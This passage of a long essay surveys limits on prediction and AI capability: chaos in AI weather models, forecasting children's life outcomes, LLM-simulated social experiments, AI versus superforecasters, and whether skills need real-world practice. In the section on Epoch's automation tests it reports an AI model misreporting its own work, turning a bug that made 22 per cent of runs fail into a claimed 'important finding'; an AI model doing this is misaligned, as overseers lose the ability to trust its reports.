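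But nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires the later weather. It is also unclear whether the real starting state contained the information needed to make them. GraphCast is itself chaotic. Small errors double in about a day, so tiny changes at the start can produce very different weather weeks later, and someone who knows what happened can search for changes that reproduce it. Vonich and Hakim reply that the adjusted forecast had to match a long series of states, not just the last one, and that they could change only about 1.6 per cent as many numbers as they had to match. This makes it harder to get a match just by exploiting the chaos, but successive weather maps are so similar that the difficulty is smaller than it sounds.

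As a partial check, the researchers gave the adjusted starting states to a second model, Pangu-Weather, a network from the Chinese company Huawei. Its error fell most on day four, by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast on the same day. Some of the difference arose because Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data. The rest suggests that many of the changes made up for faults in GraphCast.

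Vonich and Hakim have since become less confident themselves. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026), they adjusted GraphCast instead of the starting state, separately for each of 36 dates. This reduced the error over ten days by 76 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for adjusting the starting state and 80 per cent for adjusting both. Even with only 1,536 adjustable numbers, in a model that has about 36 million, the error at ten days fell by 71 per cent. So a large improvement with hindsight doesn't show whether the error came from the starting state or the model.

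They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. With this rule, GraphCast's error fell by 31 per cent instead of 79, and Pangu-Weather's by 21 per cent instead of 14. Some of the changes may therefore be real corrections, but Pangu-Weather was no longer an independent check, because the changes had been selected for improving its forecasts of weather that was already known. Vonich and Hakim now call their earlier interpretation of the 30-day result uncertain.

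### Models without the butterfly effect

Another reason for doubt is that errors grow slowly and steadily in most AI weather models, whereas in physics-based models very small errors grow explosively at first, as Lorenz expected. Hassanzadeh and colleagues traced this difference to the training data, which record the weather only at intervals of hours and on a coarse grid. They tested this on a simple artificial atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network given only the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them about seven times better than a network given everything, but its errors grew about eight times too slowly. It had learned the average effect of the fast variables without the errors they cause.

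The same thing seems to happen with real weather. Pangu-Weather comes in four versions, with time steps ranging from one hour to 24. The 24-hour version gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days and lacks the butterfly effect. The one-hour version shows something like the effect, but its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. It also feeds its output back 24 times as often, so accumulated errors may explain part of the drop. More strikingly, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network to run the weather backwards, and its results stayed usefully accurate for 6.5 days. A physics-based model fails at this almost at once, because friction and mixing destroy information, much as stirring coffee removes any trace of how the milk went in.

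Newer models that generate many possible forecasts may not have solved the problem. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them and reports that they poorly reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors. The evidence comes from a single starting date, and the failure is clear in only one model, NeuralGCM. In the other three, the small-scale differences between forecasts were already as large as they could get at the first step. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ran nine AI models for a simulated year and found that the stable ones remove noise added to their inputs. Such a model would tend to smooth away the disturbances that limit real forecasts.

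The month-long horizon may thus be a property of GraphCast rather than of the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that small-scale errors barely affect large weather systems and that AI models correctly leave them out. The experiments so far can't settle this because they all judged the long forecasts with hindsight. A method that found better starting states using only earlier observations, and then accurately forecast the following month, would provide much stronger evidence.

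Forecasters can make useful predictions more than two weeks ahead by predicting less detail. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, trained a model to forecast only the slowly changing parts of the weather. The model is about as good as the leading physics-based system, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and better on several measures five to six weeks ahead. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) addresses the shortage of weather records by using an existing AI model to generate more than 10,000 years of artificial weather. A second model, trained on this data, makes a long-range forecast in one step, with skill comparable to that of the European centre's system.

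### What chaos leaves open

Chaos limits forecasts of particular events, such as whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon next spring, but it does not prevent anyone from learning the laws behind them. The laws of the pinball game are school geometry, and a physicist can test them one bounce at a time. Chaos can also make a law easier to determine precisely, because it magnifies small differences. In the ideal game, someone who records 12 bounces can work out where the ball started to within about the width of an atom, and a tiny error in the assumed size of the discs would show up just as clearly.

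Researchers can also study the average effects of interventions despite chaos. They can't know how much rain would have fallen on a particular day if a pilot had not seeded the clouds, but they can toss a coin on each suitable day to decide whether to seed, then compare average rainfall on seeded and unseeded days. If rainfall on such days typically varies by 75 per cent of its average, the rule of thumb for clinical trials implies that detecting a 10 per cent increase takes about 900 seeded and 900 unseeded days, so the experiment would be slow.

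Averages are less reliable when the system itself keeps changing. Heninger and Johnson point out that in some chaotic systems the statistics drift unpredictably too, or depend on how the system started. A superintelligence might find patterns in these systems that people have missed, but it could not assume that the next century would have the same averages as the last.

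## Predicting people and social events

Averages across people are also easier to predict than individual outcomes. An insurer can forecast how many of its customers will crash their cars next year much more accurately than which ones will. When a prediction about one person is wrong, the cause may be irreducible error, a poor model or too little data.

Suppose a sociologist wants to predict *y*, a teenager's average grade, from *x*, the family's answers to a survey. Let $m(x)$ be the true average for all teenagers whose families would give the same answers, and $f(x)$ the prediction of a model trained on one sample of families. A different sample would have produced a slightly different model, so let $\bar f(x)$ be the average prediction over all such samples. For a new teenager, the expected squared error is

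$$\mathbb E(y-f)^2=\mathbb E(y-m)^2+\mathbb E(m-\bar f)^2+\mathbb E(\bar f-f)^2.$$

The terms on the right are, in order, the irreducible error, the error from a poor model and the error from too little data. The irreducible error exists because teenagers with identical answers still get different grades.

Social scientists usually report $R^2$, which is 0 for a model that does no better than guessing the average and 1 for perfect predictions. A score of 0.2 means that the squared error is 80 per cent of what guessing the average would give, so the typical error is only about 11 per cent smaller. The score doesn't show how much of the remaining error is irreducible given the current inputs. All of it might be, or better models and more data might remove most of it. New inputs, such as a question about the teenager's teachers, might shrink even the irreducible part.

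### Individual lives

In 2020 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues published the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict how children's lives would turn out. It used a survey that had followed more than 4,200 families in large American cities since the children's births around 1999. The 160 teams had almost 13,000 variables from the children's first nine years and had to predict six outcomes at age 15. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) reports that the best $R^2$ was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for layoffs. The winning models did only modestly better than a linear regression on four variables that an expert chose.

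A low $R^2$ doesn't make a prediction useless, especially for rare events. Suppose 10 per cent of parents lose their jobs, and a model correctly separates the third of parents whose risk is 20 per cent from the rest, whose risk is 5 per cent. Its $R^2$ is only about 0.06, although one group's risk is four times the other's.

Six outcomes are too few to show whether some parts of life are more predictable than others. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (October 2026) used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, from how often the child ate breakfast to the household's income. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, using standard methods such as regression, decision trees and small neural networks. They chose the best model on one part of the data and scored it on another, so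 that a model that did well by chance would not inflate the results. So far they have used only half of the families and are keeping the rest for a final check.

The median $R^2$ was 0.03. For 31 per cent of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. The groups in the table overlap because the researchers sorted the outcomes in more than one way.

| Kind of outcome | Median $R^2$ |
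|---|---|
| Height and weight | 0.49 |
| About a parent only | 0.11 |
| About a parent and the child | 0.03 |
| About the child only | 0.02 |
| About other people, such as friends and neighbours | 0.00 |
| Scales that combine several answers | 0.06 |
| All outcomes that are not scales | 0.02 |

The most predictable outcome, at 0.63, was whether the child's main carer was married to the other biological parent. Household income scored 0.53. Marital status and income tend to persist, so earlier answers predict later ones well. But parents were also more predictable than children on questions nobody had asked in earlier years, perhaps because adults' lives are more settled.

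Scales are probably easier to predict than single answers because averaging partly cancels out the random influences on each answer. The scale for material hardship averages 11 answers. If half the variation in each answer were predictable and the other half independent noise, the highest possible $R^2$ would be 0.5 for one answer but 0.92 for the average of 11.

Complex models predicted outcomes only slightly better than simple ones. Cantrell and colleagues compared the winning model for each outcome with a regression on the single most useful variable, and the median gain in $R^2$ was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, it was 0.06. The gain for the child's height was 0.29, but the regression in that comparison used only the child's sex. Adding one more variable, height at age nine relative to other children, brought the simple regression level with the best of the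 thousands of models.

### Are lives unpredictable, or is the survey too thin?

Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that low scores like these do not prove that lives are inherently unpredictable. To draw that conclusion, researchers would have to show that their best models come close to the best possible one, which requires varied methods and enough data. They would also have to show that they had measured the right things.

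The 160 teams in the Challenge tried most of the methods then available, but they had little data, with three times as many variables as families. In the larger study, each model trained on at most about 1,700 families. An ordinary regression with 50 variables and 1,700 families loses roughly 3 per cent of the variance (50/1,700) by fitting chance patterns in the sample. That loss would cancel a real pattern as strong as the median score. Cantrell and colleagues also tried models with fewer variables and methods that limit this error, but a weak pattern spread over hundreds of variables would still be hard to find.

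Asking better questions might improve predictions more than adding data on more families. In a 2026 study of births and adoptions in the Netherlands, which Cantrell and colleagues cite, a small survey gave better predictions than government records covering far more people. The main reason was that the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children. Those intentions could not be fully recovered from the records, however much computing was used.

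Another group of researchers interviewed 40 children and their families from the Challenge, focusing on children whose grades the models had predicted badly. They found that some survey answers were wrong or too coarse. One girl had done better than predicted because of strong support from people outside her household, which the survey hadn't asked about. Other predictions were wrong because of events that happened after the children were surveyed at age nine. A better survey could fix the first two problems, but it couldn't record later events.

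The results may also be less applicable to people in general, because these families were poorer than average and adolescence is an unsettled time. In a study of Americans in their forties, models predicted hourly wages with an $R^2$ of 0.53, although they predicted total income and employment poorly. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that predictions from the data usually available are likely to be poor, particularly for young and marginalised people. A more capable AI would probably predict little better from the same survey, but might predict much better if it could keep asking its own questions as the child grew up.

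### Experiments on groups

Predicting an average effect can be much easier than predicting how individuals will respond. Suppose reading a message raises people's support for a policy by 5 points on a 100-point scale, and support has a standard deviation of 25 points. Whether someone read the message then explains only about 1 per cent of the variation in support between individuals. But if 1,000 people read it and 1,000 don't, the difference between the two groups' averages will usually be within about 2 points of the true effect. A model could therefore predict the result of the experiment well even if it predicted individual participants' support poorly.

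In 2024 Hewitt and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4 could predict the direction and relative strength of effects across a wide range of social science experiments, in many cases more reliably than human experts (summarised in Madden, 2025, *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*). Some of the experiments were unpublished, so the model could not simply have remembered those results.

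Later studies extended this work. A 2025 study found that language models could also predict the results of economic experiments in everyday settings, but less accurately where gender, ethnicity or social norms mattered. Another repeated experiments on the effects of media with AI-generated characters and reproduced most of the main findings. Park and colleagues built agents from long interviews with real people. The agents predicted those people's answers to a standard American survey almost as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers when asked again. This is one of the few cases in which researchers can measure the upper limit on predictive accuracy, because they can ask the same person the same question twice.

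Models reproduce people's average answers better than the variation among them. Madden cites experiments in which simulated answers clustered too tightly and were often closer to the correct answer than those of real people. Such a sample can give the right average while hiding disagreement, so a researcher who treated a thousand simulated answers as a thousand people would be far too confident. Models can also give different predictions depending on the order in which they generate the simulated people, though the order should make no difference.

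### Simulated societies

Prediction gets harder when people respond to one another. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (August 2026) had groups of AI agents play games with well-known human results. In one game, each of four players gets 20 points per round and chooses how many to put into a common pool. Every point in the pool gives each player 0.4 points, so a player who contributes a point ends up 0.6 points worse off, while the group receives 1.6. People typically contribute about half their points at first and about 15 per cent by the tenth round.

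Of the 11 models with enough data, eight began within 10 percentage points of the human average, but none ended that close. Contributions rose in seven models, stayed the same in three, and fell in only one, which had started at 15 per cent, where people finish. Some of the matches at the start may be coincidental. One model contributed exactly half its points on average in every run, which could reflect a bias towards the middle of the scale.

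The end of the game is harder to match than the start because a small error in how players react to one another grows over the rounds into a large error about the group. If everyone contributes 87.5 per cent of the previous round's average, contributions fall from 50 to 15 per cent over nine further rounds. If they contribute 97 per cent instead, the game ends at 38 per cent. Bin Tareaf also ran a much older kind of simulation, in which agents follow a fixed rule for matching what others contribute. Its contributions fell from 48 to 7 per cent, which is closer to human behaviour than any of the language models' results.

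Other games gave similar results. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players both do well if they cooperate, but each can gain by betraying the other. People cooperate in 20 to 50 per cent of rounds, and none of the 12 models fell within that range. Reversing the order of the two choices lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. When players in the common-pool game can pay to punish one another, people contribute more, but four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare contributed less.

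Bin Tareaf also tested whether the models were working out how to play or repeating results they had read. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. He changed the rules so that a player who rejected an offer got 40 points. A player who wants as many points as possible should now reject anything below 40, but only one model did so consistently. Another rejected offers of 30 or less and accepted offers of 33 and 37. People playing the ordinary game start accepting offers at about the same level, which suggests that the model was following the familiar result. A third model accepted every offer, even one of 10 points.

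These models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the results don't show what the leading models would do. The model that followed the new rules was the only one trained to reason step by step, which suggests that stronger models would respond better to incentives. But that would not necessarily make them more like people, because a perfectly selfish reasoner would contribute nothing to the common pool from the first round, whereas people start by contributing half and later change how much they give.

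### Forecasting events

AI has done much better at forecasting real events. In the usual test, a forecaster gives a probability *p* that an event will happen by a deadline, such as a country holding an election by June. The forecast's Brier score is $(p-1)^2$ if the event happens and $p^2$ if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25.

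If the best possible probability, given everything a forecaster could know, is *q*, the expected Brier score is

$$q(1-q)+(p-q)^2.$$

The first term is irreducible, and only the second depends on skill. When *q* is 70 per cent, a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.21, and someone who says 60 per cent has an expected score of 0.22. Differences in skill can therefore be small compared with the irreducible term, and detecting them takes many questions.

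The Forecasting Research Institute uses a test called ForecastBench to compare AI systems with superforecasters, people whose forecasts have been exceptionally accurate. The test continually adds new questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and software generates the rest from data such as share prices and economic statistics. Nobody knows the answers yet, so they can't be in a model's training data.

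Earlier in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters still led AI by 0.017 Brier points, and the institute expected AI to catch up around November. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably already caught up. The best system, from Cassi AI, uses several models to search for information, break questions into parts and combine forecasts. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance about 41 per cent of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14 to 16 per cent. These figures are consistent with equal accuracy but can't establish it.

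Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which often concern unusual events and so require more judgement. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the published data, compares both sets of forecasts with the market prices on the day they were due. Negative numbers mean a better score than the market's.

| Forecaster | Brier score minus the market's | 95% interval |
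|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 |
| Cassi's system | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 |

The system's lead over the superforecasters is 0.0047, far less than the uncertainty in either score. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had been settled. The width of the superforecasters' interval suggests that the gap between their score and the market's varied by about 0.065 from question to question. If the gap between two forecasters varies as much, reliably detecting a lead of 0.01 would take about 340 shared questions, and detecting a lead of 0.005 would take about 1,350. AI could therefore be slightly ahead of or slightly behind the best human forecasters without ForecastBench showing it.

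### Objections to the comparison

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, responded in *Not So Fast*. Its main objection was that the human forecasts all date from July 2024. The AI systems answered other questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty, which the institute itself says becomes less reliable with time. The superforecasters also had little chance to update their forecasts and worked largely alone, although teams that discuss questions do better. And some of the "market" questions were simple matters of record, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

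Another objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench tells forecasters each market's price ten days before their forecasts are due, and the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated with those prices at 0.994. Dominus shows how much the prices help. On an index where always answering 50 per cent scores 50, ForecastBench's own basic models scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by repeating the price unchanged. Cassi's system scored 76.6, so it was probably doing more than copying. The superforecasters, who also saw the prices, scored 75.6.

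With many entries, a few will do well by luck. Of the 527 forecasters that Dominus tested, 442 did demonstrably worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters each did demonstrably better. Dominus considers it fair to leave out the correction for these two because other people had already singled them out. That reason is good for the superforecasters but weaker for Cassi's system, which had attracted attention by leading the same table on largely the same questions. Early leads have also faded. In March four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the superforecasters on a preliminary table, but by April only one still was, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

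Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. The AI system relied heavily on the market's forecasts and only equalled them, while superforecasters have consistently beaten the market. In September 2025, for example, they were certain of a rate cut when market prices implied a probability in the low 90s. But being certain instead of 92 per cent sure improves a Brier score by only 0.0064, so it would take many such decisions to show a real advantage.

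The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. The forecasting site Metaculus has compared AI with people who answered the same questions at about the same time, which avoids the problem of old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score of a team of leading bots against a team of Metaculus's professional forecasters, where zero means a draw.

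| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. The professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and bots individually. In September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to the public, for the first time, and others came second and fifth. One man in Texas had built the winning bot in less than 150 hours. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cautions that the human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world and that the contest covers only about four months. Together, these results make it likely that the best AI systems have caught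 up with the best people on short-term questions, though ForecastBench alone could not show it.

### Has AI caught up, or reached a ceiling?

In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly when the humans work in teams with simple software. They expect much of the remaining error in such forecasts to be irreducible. Their prediction can now be tested against AI's progress.

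They would expect parity, but parity would also appear if AI were passing the human level on its way up. The bots' score rose by about 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, but by only one point the following season. That might be the start of a plateau, or just measurement noise. In July, Astral Codex Ten expected the answer to begin to emerge within a year and be decisive within two. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the room for improvement depends on how far accuracy is from its ceiling, not on how low it is now, and nobody has measured that distance for world events.

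There are some reasons to think the ceiling is higher. A 2015 study described in the Hindustan Times found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Most people were therefore well below any ceiling, which fits Sotala's argument that human ability is unlikely to stop exactly at the limit. AI systems also have faults that developers could fix. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, reports that the systems can't read some web pages, sometimes misapply probability and are sometimes too confident. If a system with these faults equals the best people, fixing the faults should put it ahead, unless they hardly affect its score.

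People and AI may also score alike because they make the same mistakes. Both see the market price, and both usually start from how often similar events have happened before. This method has worked badly for predicting AI progress. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, leading human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems (seven famous problems in mathematics) that year, but AI did solve one. One surprise is weak evidence, but forecasters had underestimated AI progress year after year. Some AI experts did better, so forecasters could have avoided at least part of the error.

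AI has reached parity on these questions, but superforecasters still seem to be better at conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock-market crash, although AI is improving. Causal questions are harder still. For example, the economy might do badly after an opposition victory because it was already failing and voters had blamed the government for it. A forecaster could correctly predict that an opposition victory and a bad economy would go together without knowing whether the new government would do any harm.

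To study such questions, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a computer game in which players build rival civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what the decision caused. They can also replay the game without changing anything to see how much the outcome varies by chance, which gives them a direct estimate of the irreducible error. They can't replay a real election, so the game may show how well AI handles causal questions but not how close its political forecasts are to the best achievable accuracy.

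## Knowledge that comes only from practice and exchange

Researchers can replay a decision in Freeciv because the program calculates the consequences of every move. Someone who opens a restaurant has to learn from the customers instead. Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that most valuable skills also require this kind of real-world feedback, so AI systems that improve one another inside a data centre would not become superintelligent at everything. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. For example, a school that teaches only to the exam may raise its marks without teaching its pupils much else. Reed expects an isolated AI to improve at its tests in the same way, but not at the jobs the tests represent.

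### Reed's argument

Reed's premise is that skill needs practice. He notes that AI has outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but hasn't come close to practising law, and that it could still lose at noughts and crosses. He thinks models' abilities are uneven because they have had a chance to practise some tasks and not others. Developers fill the gaps one at a time. At Mechanize, a company that builds practice tasks for AI, an engineer spends about a week turning one failure into an exercise.

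Reed also claims that most work leaves no record of how people do it. Programming is an exception, because the work is itself text and much of it is online. For most other jobs, the internet contains descriptions, commentary and advice. Reed compares learning a job from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He guesses that without the internet, getting AI to program as well as it does today would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. Ten billion hours is about five million years of full-time work.

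Better sample efficiency can't help if the records don't exist, because even a very efficient learner needs some examples. Reed doubts that simulation can replace the missing records, since an AI can't easily judge its own success at a task it doesn't yet understand. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular test. And to simulate a market, the AI would have to know what customers want, which they may not know themselves until someone offers it. Reed concludes that broad superintelligence will need deployment data, the records of what happens when AI does real work for real users.

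Goodhart's law still partly applies in deployment. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that training always leaves some gap between what a model does and what its developers intended, however well they specify the goal. An AI that runs a restaurant to maximize monthly profit might neglect roof repairs. Real customers' reactions are a better measure than a test, but developers still have to choose which reactions to count.

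### Hayek and Polanyi

Reed calls his point about markets Hayekian, although a footnote credits Ludwig von Mises. Mises argued in 1920 that planners without market prices could not tell which use of a machine was worth most. Friedrich Hayek developed the idea in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, which focuses on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which opportunities will be gone next week. Nobody has all these facts, and many would be out of date before a statistician could collect them. Prices let people act on these facts anyway. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why the price rose.

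But the shipper knows about the half-empty steamer before any price moves, and an AI system that read the shipping company's messages could know as soon as the shipper did. The 1945 essay is therefore mostly about knowledge that exists but is scattered. Reed's claim is closer to Hayek's 1968 lecture *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, which describes competition as a way to discover facts that nobody would otherwise know. Hayek remarked there that a contest would be pointless if everyone knew the winner in advance.

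The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi was concerned with skills. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). His best-known example, from an earlier book, is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who leans at an angle $\theta$ while moving at speed *v* must steer along a curve of radius

$$R=\frac{v^2}{g\tan\theta}$$

to stay upright, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a lean of 10 degrees, that is about 14 metres at 5 metres per second and 58 metres at twice the speed. Hardly any cyclists know the formula, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off.

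Machines can sometimes acquire tacit knowledge. Polanyi also pointed out that people recognise faces without being able to say how, and neural networks have since learned to do it from labelled photographs, without needing an explanation of the skill. Where examples are missing, a learner has to practise. Patel compares instructing a language model to teaching the saxophone by letting each pupil try once, then giving the next pupil, who has never played, written notes on what went wrong. The blogger thezvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, replied that with enough attempts and the right equipment, a programmer could make a robot play almost perfectly. No single pupil would then need to remember, but somebody would still have to make the attempts.

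### Skill without human records

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games. It began with the rules and random moves, played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, and then won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. This shows that a machine can reach great skill without studying people. But the rules of Go gave the program a perfect simulator and an undisputed result at the end of every game. DeepMind's later MuZero had to work out the rules for itself, but a simulator that applied those rules still ran the games and determined who had won.

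Go also has two players with exactly opposed interests, which makes self-play unusually reliable. For such games, the mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that

$$\max_x\min_y u(x,y)=\min_y\max_x u(x,y),$$

where *x* and *y* are the players' strategies, which may include random choices, and *u* is the first player's average winnings. A player who finds the best *x* is sure of at least this average against anyone, and so needs to know nothing about how people play. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, choosing each option a third of the time breaks even against any opponent.

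The guarantee disappears when there are more players or when their interests partly coincide. In the ultimatum game, two selfish programs that learned only from each other might settle on offers of one point out of 100, which most people would refuse. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin et al., 2021) reports the same problem in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory and need one another's support. A program that learned entirely by self-play became superhuman at a two-player version, but in the full game its strategy was incompatible with those of programs trained on human games. The paper concludes that self-play alone may not be enough for superhuman play in the full game. Players follow conventions that could have been different, as drivers do when they keep to the left, so a newcomer has to observe which ones they chose.

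Recent models have also done well at tasks they had little or no specific practice in. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent at controlling a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6 per cent for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 beat most systems built for robots, and it improved even on tasks it had never explicitly trained for. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes the same model turning a small USB keyboard into a games console on its first try, apparently without any public instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels in ARC-AGI-3, a test set in unfamiliar environments.

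These results are hard to reconcile with Reed's view that AI becomes good only at what it practises. They are weaker evidence against his claim about missing information, because in both cases the model could get what it needed without waiting for anyone. Fable 5.2 worked out the keyboard by reading the code of the two apps that control it, and an ARC environment responds immediately to every action.

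Models have had more trouble improving through experience. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models played the board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly but showed little sign of learning from it. A newer test used the video game Slay the Spire 2, which came out this year, so the models know less about it than about the original. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 35 per cent of its games at the hardest setting, while top human players win about 95 per cent. It won only 17 per cent in the original, though the sequel's hardest setting is easier. So the model played a new game reasonably well, but not as well as people who have had time to master it.

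### Can AI do Epoch's work?

Testing AI on an organisation's own work might show whether missing local knowledge holds it back, because outsiders don't know the organisation's habits and standards. In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 of its own tasks, ranging from graphic design to planning research. Each model had about as much context as a new employee, a workspace and a Google account, and made one attempt without help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of Epoch's requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision.

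In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that newer models still did not meet the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

A lack of local knowledge could explain some of this. The models did well at clearly defined work, such as coding, and badly where they had to judge what Epoch would consider informative. A new employee might also fall short on the first attempt, but would then improve with comments from colleagues, which the models did not get.

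Other failures had little to do with Epoch. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models being tested. Any careful researcher should have noticed the mistake. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. In November, models preferred their own output to better human work. A learner that misjudges its own work in this way would gain little from practising alone, which supports Reed's point about judging success.

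Fable's average also rose by 17 points in about six weeks, presumably without any practice at Epoch. If the two rounds are comparable, much of the shortfall in October came from general weaknesses that better training could fix. Epoch could measure the rest by comparing a copy of a model that had Epoch's archives and several months of editors' comments with a copy that had neither.

AI companies already have complete access to their own workplaces. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Access to the work has therefore not been enough to make the agents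 reliable at all of it. But their success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks has doubled since March, when it was 23 per cent.

The same figures support Reed's distrust of tests. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents inside OpenAI and Google can handle only much shorter tasks than benchmark trends imply. Brand and Burnham (2026) warned earlier, in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, that even benchmarks built from real work use tasks so self-contained that high scores don't show AI could do the whole job.

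### Recording how people work

In his Forethought article, Davidson accepts that AI companies lack records of most jobs but thinks they could get them quickly. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras, as he suggests, they would produce about 333 years of experience per occupation in four months. Covering all 867 occupations on the American government's list would be expensive but possible, requiring 867,000 people, or roughly one American worker in 190.

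How much can be learned in 333 years depends on the learner. At 2,000 working hours a year, 333 years is about 670,000 hours, more than 20 times as many as the GE-Act 2.0 robots had when they succeeded at 44 per cent of unfamiliar tasks. Davidson assumes a learning algorithm much more efficient than today's.

Even an efficient learner would be limited by the recordings, which would all cover the same four months. They would show thousands of foresters deciding which trees to cut, but not how the forest looked ten years later. A forester who has worked in one wood for 30 years has less total experience but has seen the results of more decisions. This matters little for cooks, who find out the same evening whether people liked the food. For work whose results take years to appear, companies would also need old records, if anyone has kept them.

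Companies may also refuse to share their data. A firm's knowledge of its trade is often its main advantage, and an AI trained on that knowledge could help its competitors. Davidson notes that AI companies now win business customers by promising never to train on their data. He suggests that an AI company could offer a firm more for its data than the firm ever expected to earn, perhaps paid in the AI company's shares, because the resulting AI would be useful across the whole economy. Or it could train a model on the firm's data for that firm's use alone, though learning would then be slower than if many firms pooled their data.

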